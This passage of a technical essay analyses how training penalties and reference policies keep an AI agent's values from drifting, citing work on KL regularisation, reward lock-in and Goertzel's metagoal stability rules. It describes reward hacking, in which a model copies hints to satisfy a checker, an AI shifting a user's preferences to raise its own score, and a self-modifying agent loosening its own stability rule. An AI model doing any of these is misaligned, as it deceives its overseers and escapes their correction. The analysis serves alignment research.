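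Sampling makes the problem worse. Trainers often estimate the KL penalty from the responses the model produces. About three-quarters of the expected pull towards asking comes from the one response in a million where the model does ask. A GRPO run with 2,048 responses per step and 200 steps produces about 410,000 responses, so it would probably never include a response where the model asks. Computing the penalty from the full list of probabilities at each position removes the sampling problem, but the factor π(1 − π) remains.

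Real models may recover faster than this. Their parameters affect responses to many prompts, so training on a different task could make asking more common again. Adaptive optimisers also enlarge small gradients, though they can enlarge noise too.

One remedy is to put the reference first in the KL divergence. The pull is then β(0.99 − π). With β = 1, this is 0.49 when the model asks half the time and 0.99 when it asks once in a million times. But this version penalises new behaviour less heavily, and estimating it by sampling requires responses from the reference model. The trainer could also apply the penalty from the start. In the example with β = 1, the probability of asking then never falls below 0.97, so asking never becomes rare enough for the pull to vanish.

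### Evidence from fine-tuned models

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tested whether a deviation penalty preserves behaviour unrelated to the training task. They trained four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming. Before and after training, they measured 15 aspects of alignment, such as whether the models refused harmful requests, agreed with users' mistaken opinions, or said they would accept correction.

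Elcock and colleagues trained some of the models by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example solutions. For the two 3-billion-parameter models, they repeated this training with a KL penalty on distance from the frozen original. They compared 112 measurements with the original model's and classed each as shifted, equivalent or indeterminate, using a margin of five percentage points.

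| Strength of the KL penalty, β | Average drift, percentage points | Shifted | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

The strongest penalty halved the average drift. The penalty acted on responses to mathematics and programming problems, yet it also preserved behaviour on very different prompts. This gives some hope that anchoring a policy also anchors some of the values behind it.

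Raising β tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, cut the drift by less than half, whereas an offset of p/β would have fallen to a tenth. This fits better with pressure that weakens as the model approaches the example solutions, in which case displacement settles at sg/(s + β). With g = 4.68 and s = 0.48, chosen to match the first and last rows, this formula predicts 4.24 and 3.87 for the rows between, close to the measured 4.26 and 3.80. Many other smooth curves would fit four averages just as well, especially since Elcock and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and task only once.

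The results also show a drawback of a fixed reference. Plain SFT improved about as many aspects of alignment as it damaged, and the penalty reduced both the improvements and the damage. The table also doesn't establish whether a drifted model would return to the reference, because each row comes from a separate model trained under its own penalty throughout. No test removed the pressure from a drifted model to see whether it recovered.

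Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker caused much less drift than SFT, with an average shift of 1.53 points compared with 4.96 across all four models. These runs used GRPO with a KL penalty, but its strength was only 0.005. If one response earned a reward 1 higher than another, the exact solution would allow the odds of the first over the second to grow by a factor of e^200. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the true limit would differ, but a penalty this weak probably did little to limit the drift. The GRPO runs also used a lower learning rate than SFT, took about half as many steps, and clipped each update, any of which could have reduced the drift.

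Elcock and colleagues also compared the models' activations on examples with opposite behaviour for each of seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, and measured how far apart the two groups were. SFT brought the groups closer together for several concepts, and a stronger KL penalty partly prevented this. In one model trained on mathematics, the separation for refusal was 0.87 of its original size at β = 0.05 and 0.92 at higher values of β.

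During supervised fine-tuning, some behaviours drifted early and then partly recovered, while the model's internal distance from the original kept growing. A trainer who watched only the responses would have seen the partial recovery but missed the growing internal distance.

### Responses that earn the same reward

If the checker accepts both a correct response and a wrong one, a KL penalty cannot make the model favour the correct one. The factor exp(r/(β+λ)) in the exact solution is the same for both responses, so it cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. A model that starts at the reference therefore keeps the reference's ratio, whatever the values of λ and β.

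Gradient training can change the ratio even though the rewards are equal. Moya and colleagues work through a small model that has one adjustable score each for a correct response, an accepted wrong response and a rejected response. As training proceeds, the log of the ratio of accepted wrong to correct responses changes at the rate

(1 − p)(p_H − p_G),

where p_G is the probability of the correct response, p_H is that of the accepted wrong one, and p is their sum. Whichever of the two is already more common gains on the other.

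They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so the model could satisfy the checker by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 per cent correct responses, 30 per cent wrong responses that the checker accepted and 40 per cent responses that it rejected.

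After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. If the starting policy matched the mixture, an exact solution would have kept correct responses as common as wrong ones that the checker accepted, and about half would have been correct. Returning to the starting policy's ratio would therefore have greatly improved this model.

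The same return towards the reference harms a model that has become better than its reference, as it did the model that had improved from 60 to 90 per cent correct. Under KL penalties with λ = 10 and β = 1, the exact solution takes that model back to 79 per cent after seven rounds and 66 per cent after twenty.

Moya and colleagues propose audits to supply the information about correctness that the penalty lacks. When they audited every accepted response, 97.2 per cent of the digit model's test responses were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted responses was nearly as good, at 95.2 per cent.

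### Recipes without a reference

Some recent training recipes, including the widely used *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), drop the reference. According to *Clipping Bottleneck* (2026), DAPO removes GRPO's explicit KL penalty and clips the probability ratio asymmetrically around the old policy, to strengthen updates towards actions with a high advantage. A higher upper limit lets a rare response become common in fewer rounds, whether it is a useful one that the model had abandoned or a new way to exploit the checker.

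Developers have different reasons for leaving the penalty out. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for scientific and mathematical reasoning, omits it because the model and its reference didn't both fit in the memory of two graphics processors. *Financial Numerical Prediction and Allocation as Token Generation* (2026) cites an observation from DAPO that the penalty works against the reward in short, structured tasks. It relies on clipping, makes at most three passes over each batch, and stops an update early when the KL divergence from the policy that produced the batch reaches 0.03. It also has a separate penalty on the model's actions, which provides some anchoring.

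*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives evidence for penalising the rate of change, but doesn't test a penalty on deviation from a fixed reference. Its models trained from scratch and had no separate reference model, so the KL penalty measured divergence from the policy that had just produced the training data. When the reward came only at the end of a task and was rarely earned, GRPO without this penalty collapsed, and its error rose during training. A recipe that clips its updates already limits the rate of change.

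Dropping the reference may not worsen performance on the task if the checker is reliable and the run is short. Harm is more likely to appear in behaviour that the checker doesn't score. If training makes the hospital's model less likely to ask before cancelling an order, clipping will slow the change, but the next run will start from the new behaviour.

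## Changing the reference when it is wrong or out of date

Without the reference, a trainer has no term that can undo drift, but a fixed reference keeps any mistakes it started with. The hospital's reference of 0.8, for example, held its weight at 0.825 when the evidence favoured 0.85. A reference that was right on the first night can go out of date as drugs, prices and patients change. The hospital needs a way to update the reference without letting the finance office's complaints change it too.

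### What a lagging anchor costs

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose personal AI assistants hold them back in this way. Each assistant keeps an estimate, M, of its user's values, V. The user learns from the environment, E, which stands for the values that would serve the user best under present conditions. The assistant also influences the user, and because its estimate rests on the past, it pulls the user towards older values. For one user, the equations are

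dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = η(V − M).

Here w is how fast the user learns from the environment, and η (λ in the paper) is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. The strength of the assistant's pull is α, which the paper calls "alignment strength". It corresponds to β, and M corresponds to the reference, except that this reference follows the user.

If the environment moves at a constant speed s, the user ends up behind it by

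s(α + η)/(ηw).

The paper's default settings are w = 0.05 and η = 0.1, with an environment that moves 0.002 per step. If every step went in the same direction, the user would trail the environment by 0.04 with no assistant, by 0.08 with α = 0.1 and by 0.24 with α = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the combined error of user and assistant rises with α whenever α is positive, so no fixed positive α is best.

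This result follows largely from the model's assumption that the environment, E, is always right, which means an anchor to the past can only do harm. Nothing in the equations corresponds to the finance office. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish adaptive drift from harmful drift, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that a strong anchor might protect people from the harmful kind. Their theorem shows how much harm an anchor does in the model, but not whether that protection would outweigh it.

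They also simulated sudden shocks by moving the environment by 0.8 in a population of 1,000 users and counting the steps until average utility returned to 90 per cent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as α rose, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and η below 0.1. After a larger shock of 1.5, users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but users with α = 0.5 were still far from the new environment when the run ended 120 steps later. These users kept using their assistants throughout, because usage in the model depends on how well the assistant matches the user, even when neither suits the environment.

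Tomašev and colleagues' equations imply that these users would have recovered, although the paper describes them as trapped. Another of their theorems shows that the effect of any shock eventually dies away. At the default settings, the slow part of the recovery has a half-life of 14 steps without an assistant, 32 steps with α = 0.1 and 89 steps with α = 0.5. A run of 120 steps is too short to distinguish a slow recovery from no recovery.

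Their remedy is to weaken the assistant's pull whenever the user's values are far from the environment. In simulation this let the user move away from the old values, but an assistant that still updated its estimate slowly stayed near them and pulled the user back once the strength of its pull, α, had recovered. Raising the update rate, η, as well largely prevented this. Both adjustments depend on the distance between V and E, which in practice someone would have to estimate from proxies. If the hospital mistook the finance office's demands for E, this remedy would weaken the pull just when the complaints were strongest.

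### A reference that follows the agent

The common remedy needs no knowledge of the right values. At each step, the reference moves a fraction η of the way towards the agent's current values:

v_ref,t+1 = v_ref,t + η(v_t − v_ref,t).

This lets a good change finish. With the hospital's λ of 2,000 and β of 10, evidence that pulls as strongly as the penalty, and η = 0.01, the weight no longer stops at 0.825. It continues towards 0.85, and the remaining gap eventually halves about every 240 nights.

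The rule also lets drift finish. Let x be the displacement from the moving reference and u = p/(λ + β) the push at each step. Combining the two updates gives

x_{t+1} = (ρ − η)x_t + u.

Without pressure, x shrinks to zero even faster than it does with a fixed reference. By the definition used so far, the values count as returning, but to a reference that has moved. Wherever the values and the reference agree, the penalty is zero and the reference has no gap to close, so neither changes. A weight can therefore settle at 0.3 as well as at 0.8, and nothing in the objective moves it back to the original.

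Under a steady push, x settles at u/(η + 1 − ρ). The reference moves by η times this amount at each step, and the values keep pace with it, so both drift at the speed

ηu/(η + 1 − ρ).

With η = 0.01, ρ = 0.9 and u = 0.1, the speed is 0.009 per step, or about 9 units in 1,000 steps. With a fixed reference, the same pressure never moves the values by more than 1 unit.

In terms of the original strengths, the long-run drift speed is p/(λ + β + β/η). A moving reference therefore acts in the long run like a pure rate penalty whose strength is that denominator, which is 110 in this example. This is about twelve times the agent's original λ of 9, so the values drift about a twelfth as fast, but they still drift without limit.

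The hospital gains much less because its rate penalty is already strong compared with β/η. With a moving reference and η = 0.01, its agent switches to the cheaper drugs on night 655 instead of night 458, whereas the agent never switches with a fixed reference and the same β.

When the pressure stops, the values and the reference move towards each other until they meet, so the values return only a small part of the way to where they started. A share η/(η + 1 − ρ) of every push, including random ones, becomes permanent; here that share is one-eleventh. With σ = 1, λ = 9 and β = 1, the standard deviation of the values is 0.94 after 10,000 steps and 9.1 after a million, whereas with a fixed reference it stays at 0.23.

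Lowering η slows the drift but also slows good changes. No value of η slows only the drift, because the reference copies the agent's current values whether or not they have improved.

Some trainers instead keep the reference fixed for a while and then reset it to the current values. Under the same pressure, the values move almost 1 unit from the reference within 100 steps. After a reset, they move the same distance from the new reference, so resetting every 100 steps produces a drift of 10 units in 1,000 steps. Resetting every 20 steps produces a drift of 44 units, because the values move fastest just after a reset.

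### Updated references in language-model training

Developers of language models update the reference mainly so that training keeps improving the model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), standard training with an automatic checker stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. A recipe called ProRL (2025) resets the reference to a recent snapshot of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes using the same technique to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The team reset the reference when validation scores fell or levelled off. The first of eight training runs ended with instability and falling scores, but after a reset, training resumed with the same settings and the scores rose again.

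Each reset also cleared the optimiser's stored state, so the recovery may not be due to the new reference. The penalty, with β = 0.0001, was a fiftieth as strong as in the GRPO runs of Elcock and colleagues. A penalty this weak would barely restrict where training could end up, but it might still slow training or make it less steady.

The validation set covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and a logic puzzle. Resetting the reference is reasonable for these skills, because later scores can reveal a bad reset. But the set would not have detected a change in, for example, how readily the model asks before acting. If that had drifted between resets, each reset would have made the drifted behaviour part of the new reference.

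An older method updates the reference in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO pushes the model to favour the preferred response more strongly than the reference does, and the push weakens as this difference grows. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) noticed that the probabilities of both responses often fall during training, while responses outside these pairs become more likely. They suspected that the weakening push makes this hard to reverse. Their method, TR-DPO, either mixes the current model into the reference at every step or replaces the reference at fixed intervals. When the reference catches up with the model, the push returns to full strength, and the model can also move further from the original reference.

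For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the best results came from mixing 50 to 60 per cent of the current model into the reference at each step, or from replacing the reference every 512 steps. At 60 per cent, the original model makes up only 1 per cent of the reference after five steps, so the penalty is close to a pure rate penalty. Gorbatovski and colleagues accept that this relaxes the limit on divergence from the original, but argue that moving away is good if it improves the metrics. At equal KL divergence from the original, models trained with an updated reference scored higher on qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is good evidence that distance from the original need not harm the qualities measured, but it can't show whether a fixed reference is still needed to protect qualities that nobody measured.

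*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents TR-DPO as the answer to a "stale reference model problem". Other researchers have removed the reference entirely to save memory, but *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites a finding that DPO without the reference constraint is prone to severe degeneration, as the model assigns extreme probabilities.

A reference can also move when nobody set out to update it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) train a model to behave the same way whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue. The model might choose a particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time when the prompt includes an argument for it, and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. Their method rewards responses that bring the first rate closer to the second. It measures the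 second rate afresh during training, so the target is the model's current behaviour without the cue. Training on one kind of prompt can change responses to the other, and the reward is zero wherever the two rates agree, whether at 5 per cent or 30.

Imran and colleagues therefore describe an optional anchor, which rewards responses to prompts without the cue for keeping the rate of the behaviour close to its value before training. They gave the anchor a weight of zero in every experiment, so its benefit is untested. They left it out because the cue pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer, and without the cue the model had no reason to prefer that answer over the other wrong ones. They also used a KL penalty to a fixed reference policy, which indirectly restrained the target rate. The anchor would matter more for a behaviour that training might shift on both kinds of prompt. If the hospital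 trained its model to cancel orders equally often with and without a complaint from the finance office, the two rates could meet well above the original 1 per cent.

### Keeping a way back

A designer who wants a moving reference can also add a weaker penalty, (β₀/2)|v − v_0|², for deviation from the original reference. Once the moving reference has caught up with the values, only this second penalty resists the pressure p, so the values settle at a displacement of p/β₀ from the original. With β₀ = 0.1 and p = 1, the displacement is 10. When the pressure stops, the values return fully to the original, but slowly, with a half-life of about 830 steps.

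The stored original can instead pull on the reference. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model this way, with a fixed set of developer-defined values, like a written constitution, pulling on the assistant's estimate of its user. The estimate settles between the user's values and the constitution, and the user feels a lasting pull towards the constitution. If the reference moves 1 per cent of the way towards the agent and 1 per cent towards the original at each step, the values here settle at 2, twice the offset with a fixed reference, and then return with a half-life of about 77 steps.

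The table compares these rules under a pressure of 1 for 1,000 steps, followed by 1,000 steps without pressure. All use λ = 9, and all but the first use β = 1.

| Reference | Distance from the original at step 1,000 | Distance at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 111 | 111 |
| Fixed at the original | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Follows the agent, η = 0.01 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 10.0 | 10.0 |
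| Follows the agent, plus a second anchor of 0.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Follows the agent and is pulled back to the original, both at 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The last two rules also resist good changes, though less than a fixed reference does. Suppose the hospital lets its main reference follow the agent and adds a second anchor at 0.8 with β₀ = 1. The evidence for 0.85 then moves the weight nearly all the way, to 0.845. The second anchor is most useful against temporary pressure, because complaints that never stopped would eventually move the weight far enough for the agent to buy the cheaper drugs. Preventing that requires a β₀ above about 4.4, and the evidence could then move the weight no further than 0.835.

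Tomašev and colleagues also object that, in a system with many users, a common anchor draws everyone towards the same point. Communities that began with different values therefore grow more alike, even if they have no contact with each other.

Another way to keep control of the reference is to change it only when a reviewer outside the agent approves. Between approvals it is fixed, so the offset stays within p/β. The danger is that the reviewer approves whatever values the agent has at the time. With β = 10, the complaints hold the hospital's weight at 0.7. If the reviewer accepts 0.7 as the new reference, the weight settles at 0.6, and if the reviewer accepts 0.6 at the next review, the weight falls towards 0.5. The agent is still buying the better drugs at both reviews and switches only after the second approval.

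Reviewers can avoid this by comparing each proposed reference with the original as well as with its predecessor, and by asking what evidence supports the new number. The discovery of degraded drugs is a reason for the move to 0.85 that doesn't depend on what the agent now prefers, whereas the move to 0.7 has no such reason. A reviewer who sees only the agent's present weight and its recent purchases can't tell these cases apart.

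A designer can also limit how far the reference may move in a given period. If the hospital's reference can fall by at most 0.02 a year, the complaints take about seven years to make the agent switch. This gives the reviewers time, but the yearly changes still add up without limit. A limit on the reference's total distance from the original is stronger. If the reference must stay between 0.75 and 0.85, the hospital can adopt the better weight, and the complaints can't push the agent's own weight below 0.65. However, someone has to change the limit to allow a correction larger than 0.05.

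### Who may approve a new reference

We could use the old values or the new ones to decide whether to approve a change to the reference, or we could ask an outsider. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar choice for people whose preferences change, sometimes because of the AI system that serves them. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can't satisfy both her earlier preferences and her present ones.

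Scoring a system by a person's current preferences rewards it for changing them. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI system that can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by exposing him to them. Bob would now rate the first exposure at −100, but once converted he would rate each further one at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, its total is positive from the third exposure on, so its best plan over any period at least that long is to convert him. An agent that approves its own new reference has the same defect, because it judges the reference by values that have already drifted.

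Relying on initial preferences protects Bob if he starts out unconverted. If he starts as a believer, the best plan is to keep him one, and to bring him back if he loses his belief. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and add that asking Bob again at intervals may not help, because if he is still a believer he will ask for more of the same. The moving reference has then reached its resting point, where it agrees with the values and updates change neither, so a mistake can persist through any number of updates.

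Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that those preferences will stay the same. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, so he comes to hate what the assistant is doing. The assistant judges its actions by his initial values but receives no penalty for changing them. A deviation penalty differs because it applies to the change in values itself.

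Another option is to judge by the preferences a person would have had without the AI system. This resembles comparing the purchasing agent with a twin trained without the finance complaints, and it allows for natural growth. But it gives up any improvement the system could have brought about, and the preferences the person would have developed without it may be bad. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy.

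An outsider's judgement is more independent, but it may not stay that way. In another version of their model, Tomašev and colleagues let the environment move towards the population's average values, as institutions do when they follow public opinion. Assistants that hold people back then hold the institutions back too, so the gap that would have revealed the problem grows more slowly. Similarly, after several years of cheaper drugs, the hospital's reviewers may regard the results as normal and see nothing to correct.

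One of the eight objectives suggests a stricter test. It accepts a policy only if the policy is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one that can't be improved under any of those sets of preferences without becoming worse under another. Carroll and colleagues say its main weakness is caution, since inaction may be the only policy that passes. The test would be stricter still for new references, because the natural comparison is then with keeping the old reference, whose choices are already the best available according to the old values. Any update that changed a choice where the old values clearly favoured one option would therefore fail, including the move from 0.8 to 0.85.

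The veto disappears if the original values include preferences about how they should be revised. Carroll and colleagues note that their framework can express such preferences only indirectly, and suggest extending it. The hospital's original standard could require the weight on quality to follow a yearly audit of patient outcomes, carried out by people who don't set the drug budget. That standard would then support the move to 0.85 once the audit found harm from degraded drugs, but would still reject a move to 0.7 based only on complaints. It would also allow the weight to fall if the audit showed the extra quality made no difference to patients.

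## Goertzel's stability goals for a self-modifying agent

The hospital could also give the agent a standard with its own revision procedure, as a goal about the agent's other goals. Goertzel's December 2024 paper is the fullest attempt to write such goals, which he calls metagoals, and it covers both keeping goals stable and letting them evolve slowly. The agent spends most of its time on ordinary goals, such as buying drugs, but puts some effort into the metagoal, which guides how it changes itself. Goertzel describes the mathematics as semi-formal and gives proof sketches rather than full proofs.

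### Changes that keep shrinking

Let G(t) be the agent's goals at time t, N a short period, and d a distance between sets of goals. The goal-stability rule is

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c·d(G(t), G(t−N)),

where c is below 1. Each change must be smaller than the one before it by at least this factor.

Taken literally, the rule is impossible to keep once the goals stop changing, because the right-hand side is then zero and no distance is less than zero. Replacing "less than" with "at most" solves this, but an agent whose goals stay the same for one period is then never allowed to change them again.

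If the latest change had size δ, the later ones can be at most cδ, c²δ, c³δ and so on. Together they come to at most

cδ/(1 − c).

With c = 0.9, the goals can move at most another nine times the size of the latest change, however long the agent runs. The rule therefore limits how far the values can drift in total, which a rate penalty doesn't do. Suppose the hospital's agent follows this rule with N equal to one night, and its first change lowers the weight on quality by 0.0005. The weight can then never fall below 0.795 if c is 0.9, or below 0.75 if c is 0.99. If c is 0.999, it can fall almost to 0.3, so the agent could still end up buying the cheaper drugs.

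The designer can't choose this limit in advance, because it depends on the size of the first change. If a bad night of feedback lowered the weight by 0.03 at the start, the rule with c = 0.9 would let it fall by 0.3 in total, from 0.8 to 0.5.

The rule also makes drift hard to undo. With c = 0.99 and the largest permitted changes, the weight is about 0.752 after 300 nights. After that it can move at most another 0.0025 in total in either direction, so it can't return to 0.8 even gradually. Returning in one night would break the rule, because it would take a change about 1,900 times as large as the last one. The hospital's correction to 0.85 would break it for the same reason.

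A sudden disturbance breaks the rule, but it also makes room for a large change afterwards. With c = 0.9, if something moves the weight by 0.1 in one night, the agent may move it by up to 0.09 the next night, in either direction. To return the weight to its original value, the agent has to start soon. If the weight stays near the displaced value for 21 nights, the remaining changes can't add up to 0.1, even if each is as large as the rule permits.

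Goertzel expects some change to continue, since the environment and the agent's own learning keep disturbing its goals. He compares the agent to a damped oscillator that receives random kicks, and expects its goals to settle into small, steady fluctuations. But an oscillator also has a spring that pulls it towards a particular position. The rule supplies only damping, which slows changes in the goals without pulling them towards any particular values.

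Suppose there is no spring, and each night's change is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random push with a standard deviation of 0.0005. The nightly changes settle at a typical size of about 0.001, as Goertzel predicts. But the displacement is the running total of these changes, and its standard deviation reaches about 0.16 after a thousand nights and keeps growing with the square root of time.

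### From small changes to a single equilibrium

Goertzel's case for the rule rests on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the function that takes a system from its present state to a later one. If some c below 1 satisfies

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c·d(x, y)

for every pair of states x and y, then F has exactly one fixed point, a state that it leaves unchanged. Applying F repeatedly leads to that point from any start. (The theorem also requires a complete space, which means roughly that the space has no gaps where a limit should be.)

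Because the agent and its environment are partly random, Goertzel applies the theorem to probability distributions. R(t) is the distribution of the agent's states over an interval of length M, where M is much larger than N. F maps R(t) to R(t+M). He argues that the metagoal makes F bring any two starting states closer together on average. The agent would then settle into the same equilibrium distribution wherever it began.

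The metagoal doesn't have this effect, because it compares one agent's goals at successive times, while the theorem compares two agents at the same time. If F is the identity map, for example, no agent's goals ever change, so every agent satisfies the rule in its "at most" form. But an agent with a weight of 0.3 and one with a weight of 0.8 stay 0.5 apart forever, and every state is a fixed point.

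Even the strict form of the rule doesn't guarantee that agents with different starting weights will settle at the same weight. Suppose two agents start with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, each weight falls by 0.0005 on the first night, and each later change is 2 per cent smaller than the last. Both agents satisfy the strict rule with c = 0.99, but they settle at 0.775 and 0.575, still 0.2 apart.

The two penalties show the difference between the conditions. Under a rate penalty and constant pressure, two agents with different values both move by p/λ at each step, so the distance between them never changes. A deviation penalty multiplies this distance by the retention factor ρ at each step, which makes the update a true contraction. Its only fixed point is p/β away from the reference, so even a true contraction doesn't guarantee that an agent returns to its original values.

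Mathematicians have studied functions whose successive steps shrink, and call them graphic contractions. Petruşel and Rus (2019), in *Graphic Contraction Principle and Applications*, discuss when their fixed points exist and when they are unique. Filip (2025), in *Metric conditions, graphic contractions and weakly Picard operators*, gives a theorem by Rus that covers the case here. If

d(F(x), F(F(x))) ≤ l·d(x, F(x))

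for every state x, with l between 0 and 1, then the sequence of states converges from any start. The limit lies within 1/(1 − l) times the first step, the same bound as above with the first step included.

To guarantee that the limit is a fixed point, the theorem must also assume that F is continuous there, meaning that applying F to states approaching the limit gives results approaching F of the limit. Without this assumption, an agent can approach goals that it would immediately abandon on reaching them. For example, suppose an agent halves its displacement every period, but jumps to a displacement of 1 if the displacement is ever exactly zero. From every starting point, each step is half the size of the last and the displacement approaches zero, but the agent has no fixed point.

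Even with this condition, there may be many fixed points, each reached from its own set of starting states. Filip obtains a single fixed point only by also assuming that there is at most one. *A unified approach to non-unique fixed points via modified C-class Ciric-type contractions* (2026) describes the limit in a related theorem as "a fixed point determined by the initial value". If disturbances can shift an agent's goals, the goals it ends up with therefore depend on those disturbances. The theorem does show that an agent whose next change is small must be near one of its fixed points, but that point could be at 0.3 as easily as at 0.8.

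These bounds also depend on how the designer measures change. They assume that a route in several stages is never shorter than the direct one, which is true of ordinary distance but not of squared distance or KL divergence. *Perimetric Contractions and Their Iterates in Complete b-Metric Spaces* (2026) restates the theorem for measures that break this assumption by a limited factor, but the restated theorem requires faster shrinkage. For squared distance, the shrinkage factor has to be below one half. Taking square roots avoids this restriction, but if squared changes shrink by a factor of 0.9, the changes themselves shrink by a factor of only about 0.95. Later movement can then reach 18 times the latest change instead of nine.

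Goertzel lists seven ways in which his argument could fail:

- The agent puts too little effort into the metagoal.
- Noise in the environment pushes states apart faster than the metagoal brings them together.
- Rare but extreme events dominate the average.
- The distance d leaves out aspects of the agent that keep drifting.
- The agent's behaviour is discontinuous, so a small difference leads to a sudden jump.
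- The agent has several possible equilibria, or its goals cycle among them.
- Later self-modifications weaken the metagoal or find ways around it.

The identity map, which leaves every state unchanged, satisfies the rule, and every state is an equilibrium of it. The rule therefore allows multiple equilibria, which Goertzel treats as a complication that some systems might have. Each system would need a separate argument to show that it doesn't have them, and more effort on the metagoal and less noise wouldn't provide one.

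A later paper assumes the missing condition outright. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, describe MetaMo, a framework for an agent's goals and moods. It requires that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c·d(x, y) + ε,

where ε is a fixed allowance. This does compare two states. Two agents under the same F eventually come within ε/(1 − c) of each other, which is 0.1 for c = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The framework tightens the update near safety limits and loosens it elsewhere, to leave room for exploration. Raising c to 0.99 everywhere would let the two agents stay up to 1 apart. The designer still has to show that a real agent meets the condition, and the place where the agents gather need not be near the goals they began with.

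### Letting the rule and the distance change

Goertzel also wants an agent to be able to improve its metagoal. In his second version, the metagoal applies the same rule to itself, so each change to it must be smaller than the last by the factor c. He argues that this strengthens the case for a single equilibrium, because the principles that guide the goals settle along with the goals. But the changes can still add up to a very different metagoal, even if each is smaller than the last.

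Goertzel keeps c fixed, but c is part of the metagoal, so an agent free to edit the metagoal might edit c too. If c starts at 0.9, and the agent raises it first by 0.01 and then each time by as much as the current c permits, c passes 1 at the fifteenth change. After that, the rule permits each change to be larger than the last.

In his third version, the distance also evolves, since a more capable agent may find better ways to compare goals. The agent uses its present distance, d_t, to compare successive goals, successive metagoals and even successive distances. For the last of these, the rule is

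d_t(d_{t+N}, d_t) < c·d_t(d_t, d_{t−N}).

The distance can measure changes to itself without contradiction, because it can be a program that compares programs. To analyse this self-reference, Goertzel imagines a fixed "super-metric" that the agent doesn't use. It measures how far the combination of goals, metagoal and distance has moved. He suggests that if the changes shrink according to the agent's own distance, they should also shrink according to the super-metric.

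This doesn't follow if the agent's distance measure gives less and less weight to something important. Suppose the agent measures a change in its goals as the change in its weight on delivery plus w times the change in its weight on quality. At first w is 1, and it falls by 0.1 in the first period. Each later fall is nine-tenths of the one before, so the changes in w shrink as required, but after 44 periods w is about 0.01.

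The agent now changes its delivery weight by 0.0008, down from 0.001, and its quality weight by 0.005, up from 0.0005. Measured by the agent's own distance, the total change falls from 0.001005 to 0.00085, which satisfies the rule with c = 0.9. A fixed distance that counts both weights equally would show a change almost four times as large as the last. Goertzel warns that the argument could fail if the distance doesn't settle quickly enough. Here it settles at exactly the permitted rate, but the argument still fails because of the distance it settles on.

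### Two rules for moderated evolution

For designers who want goals to keep evolving, Goertzel offers a rule about how much they vary. The variation over an interval is the greatest distance between the agent's goals at any two times within it. The agent estimates the largest variation that could plausibly have occurred, V, and compares it with a target, m_M. The rule is

|V_next − m_M| < c·|V_previous − m_M|,

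so the estimate moves closer to the target from one interval to the next.

Goertzel infers that the goals will stay within a bounded range. But like a cap on each step, the rule lets changes add up from one interval to the next. With a target of 0.05 a year, the hospital's agent could meet it exactly and still be buying the cheaper drugs within five years.

The target is also a problem for an agent that is already steady. Suppose the agent's estimate of its plausible variation is zero, the target is 0.05 and c is 0.9. The estimate must exceed 0.005 after one year and be more than halfway to the target after seven, even though nothing is wrong with the agent's goals. The agent would have to change its goals more or become less predictable to itself. A ceiling would avoid this, because the agent would not need to correct variation below it.

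The other rule caps each change, so that d(G(t+N), G(t)) ≤ k. It also requires that, with high probability, the agent's possible future states lie in a compact and convex set and each state depends continuously on the states before it. Compactness means, roughly, that every state the agent might reach is close to one of a finite list of examples. Goertzel suggests that limits on hardware and energy could ensure compactness for some time. Convexity means that a blend of two workable states is also workable, and continuity means that small changes now lead to small changes later.

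These are the conditions of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Every continuous function that maps a nonempty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space into itself has at least one fixed point. Goertzel uses Schauder's theorem, which extends this result to infinite-dimensional spaces, because distributions over an agent's possible states may need infinitely many dimensions. Unlike the contraction theorem, neither result implies that the fixed point is unique or that applying F repeatedly leads to it.

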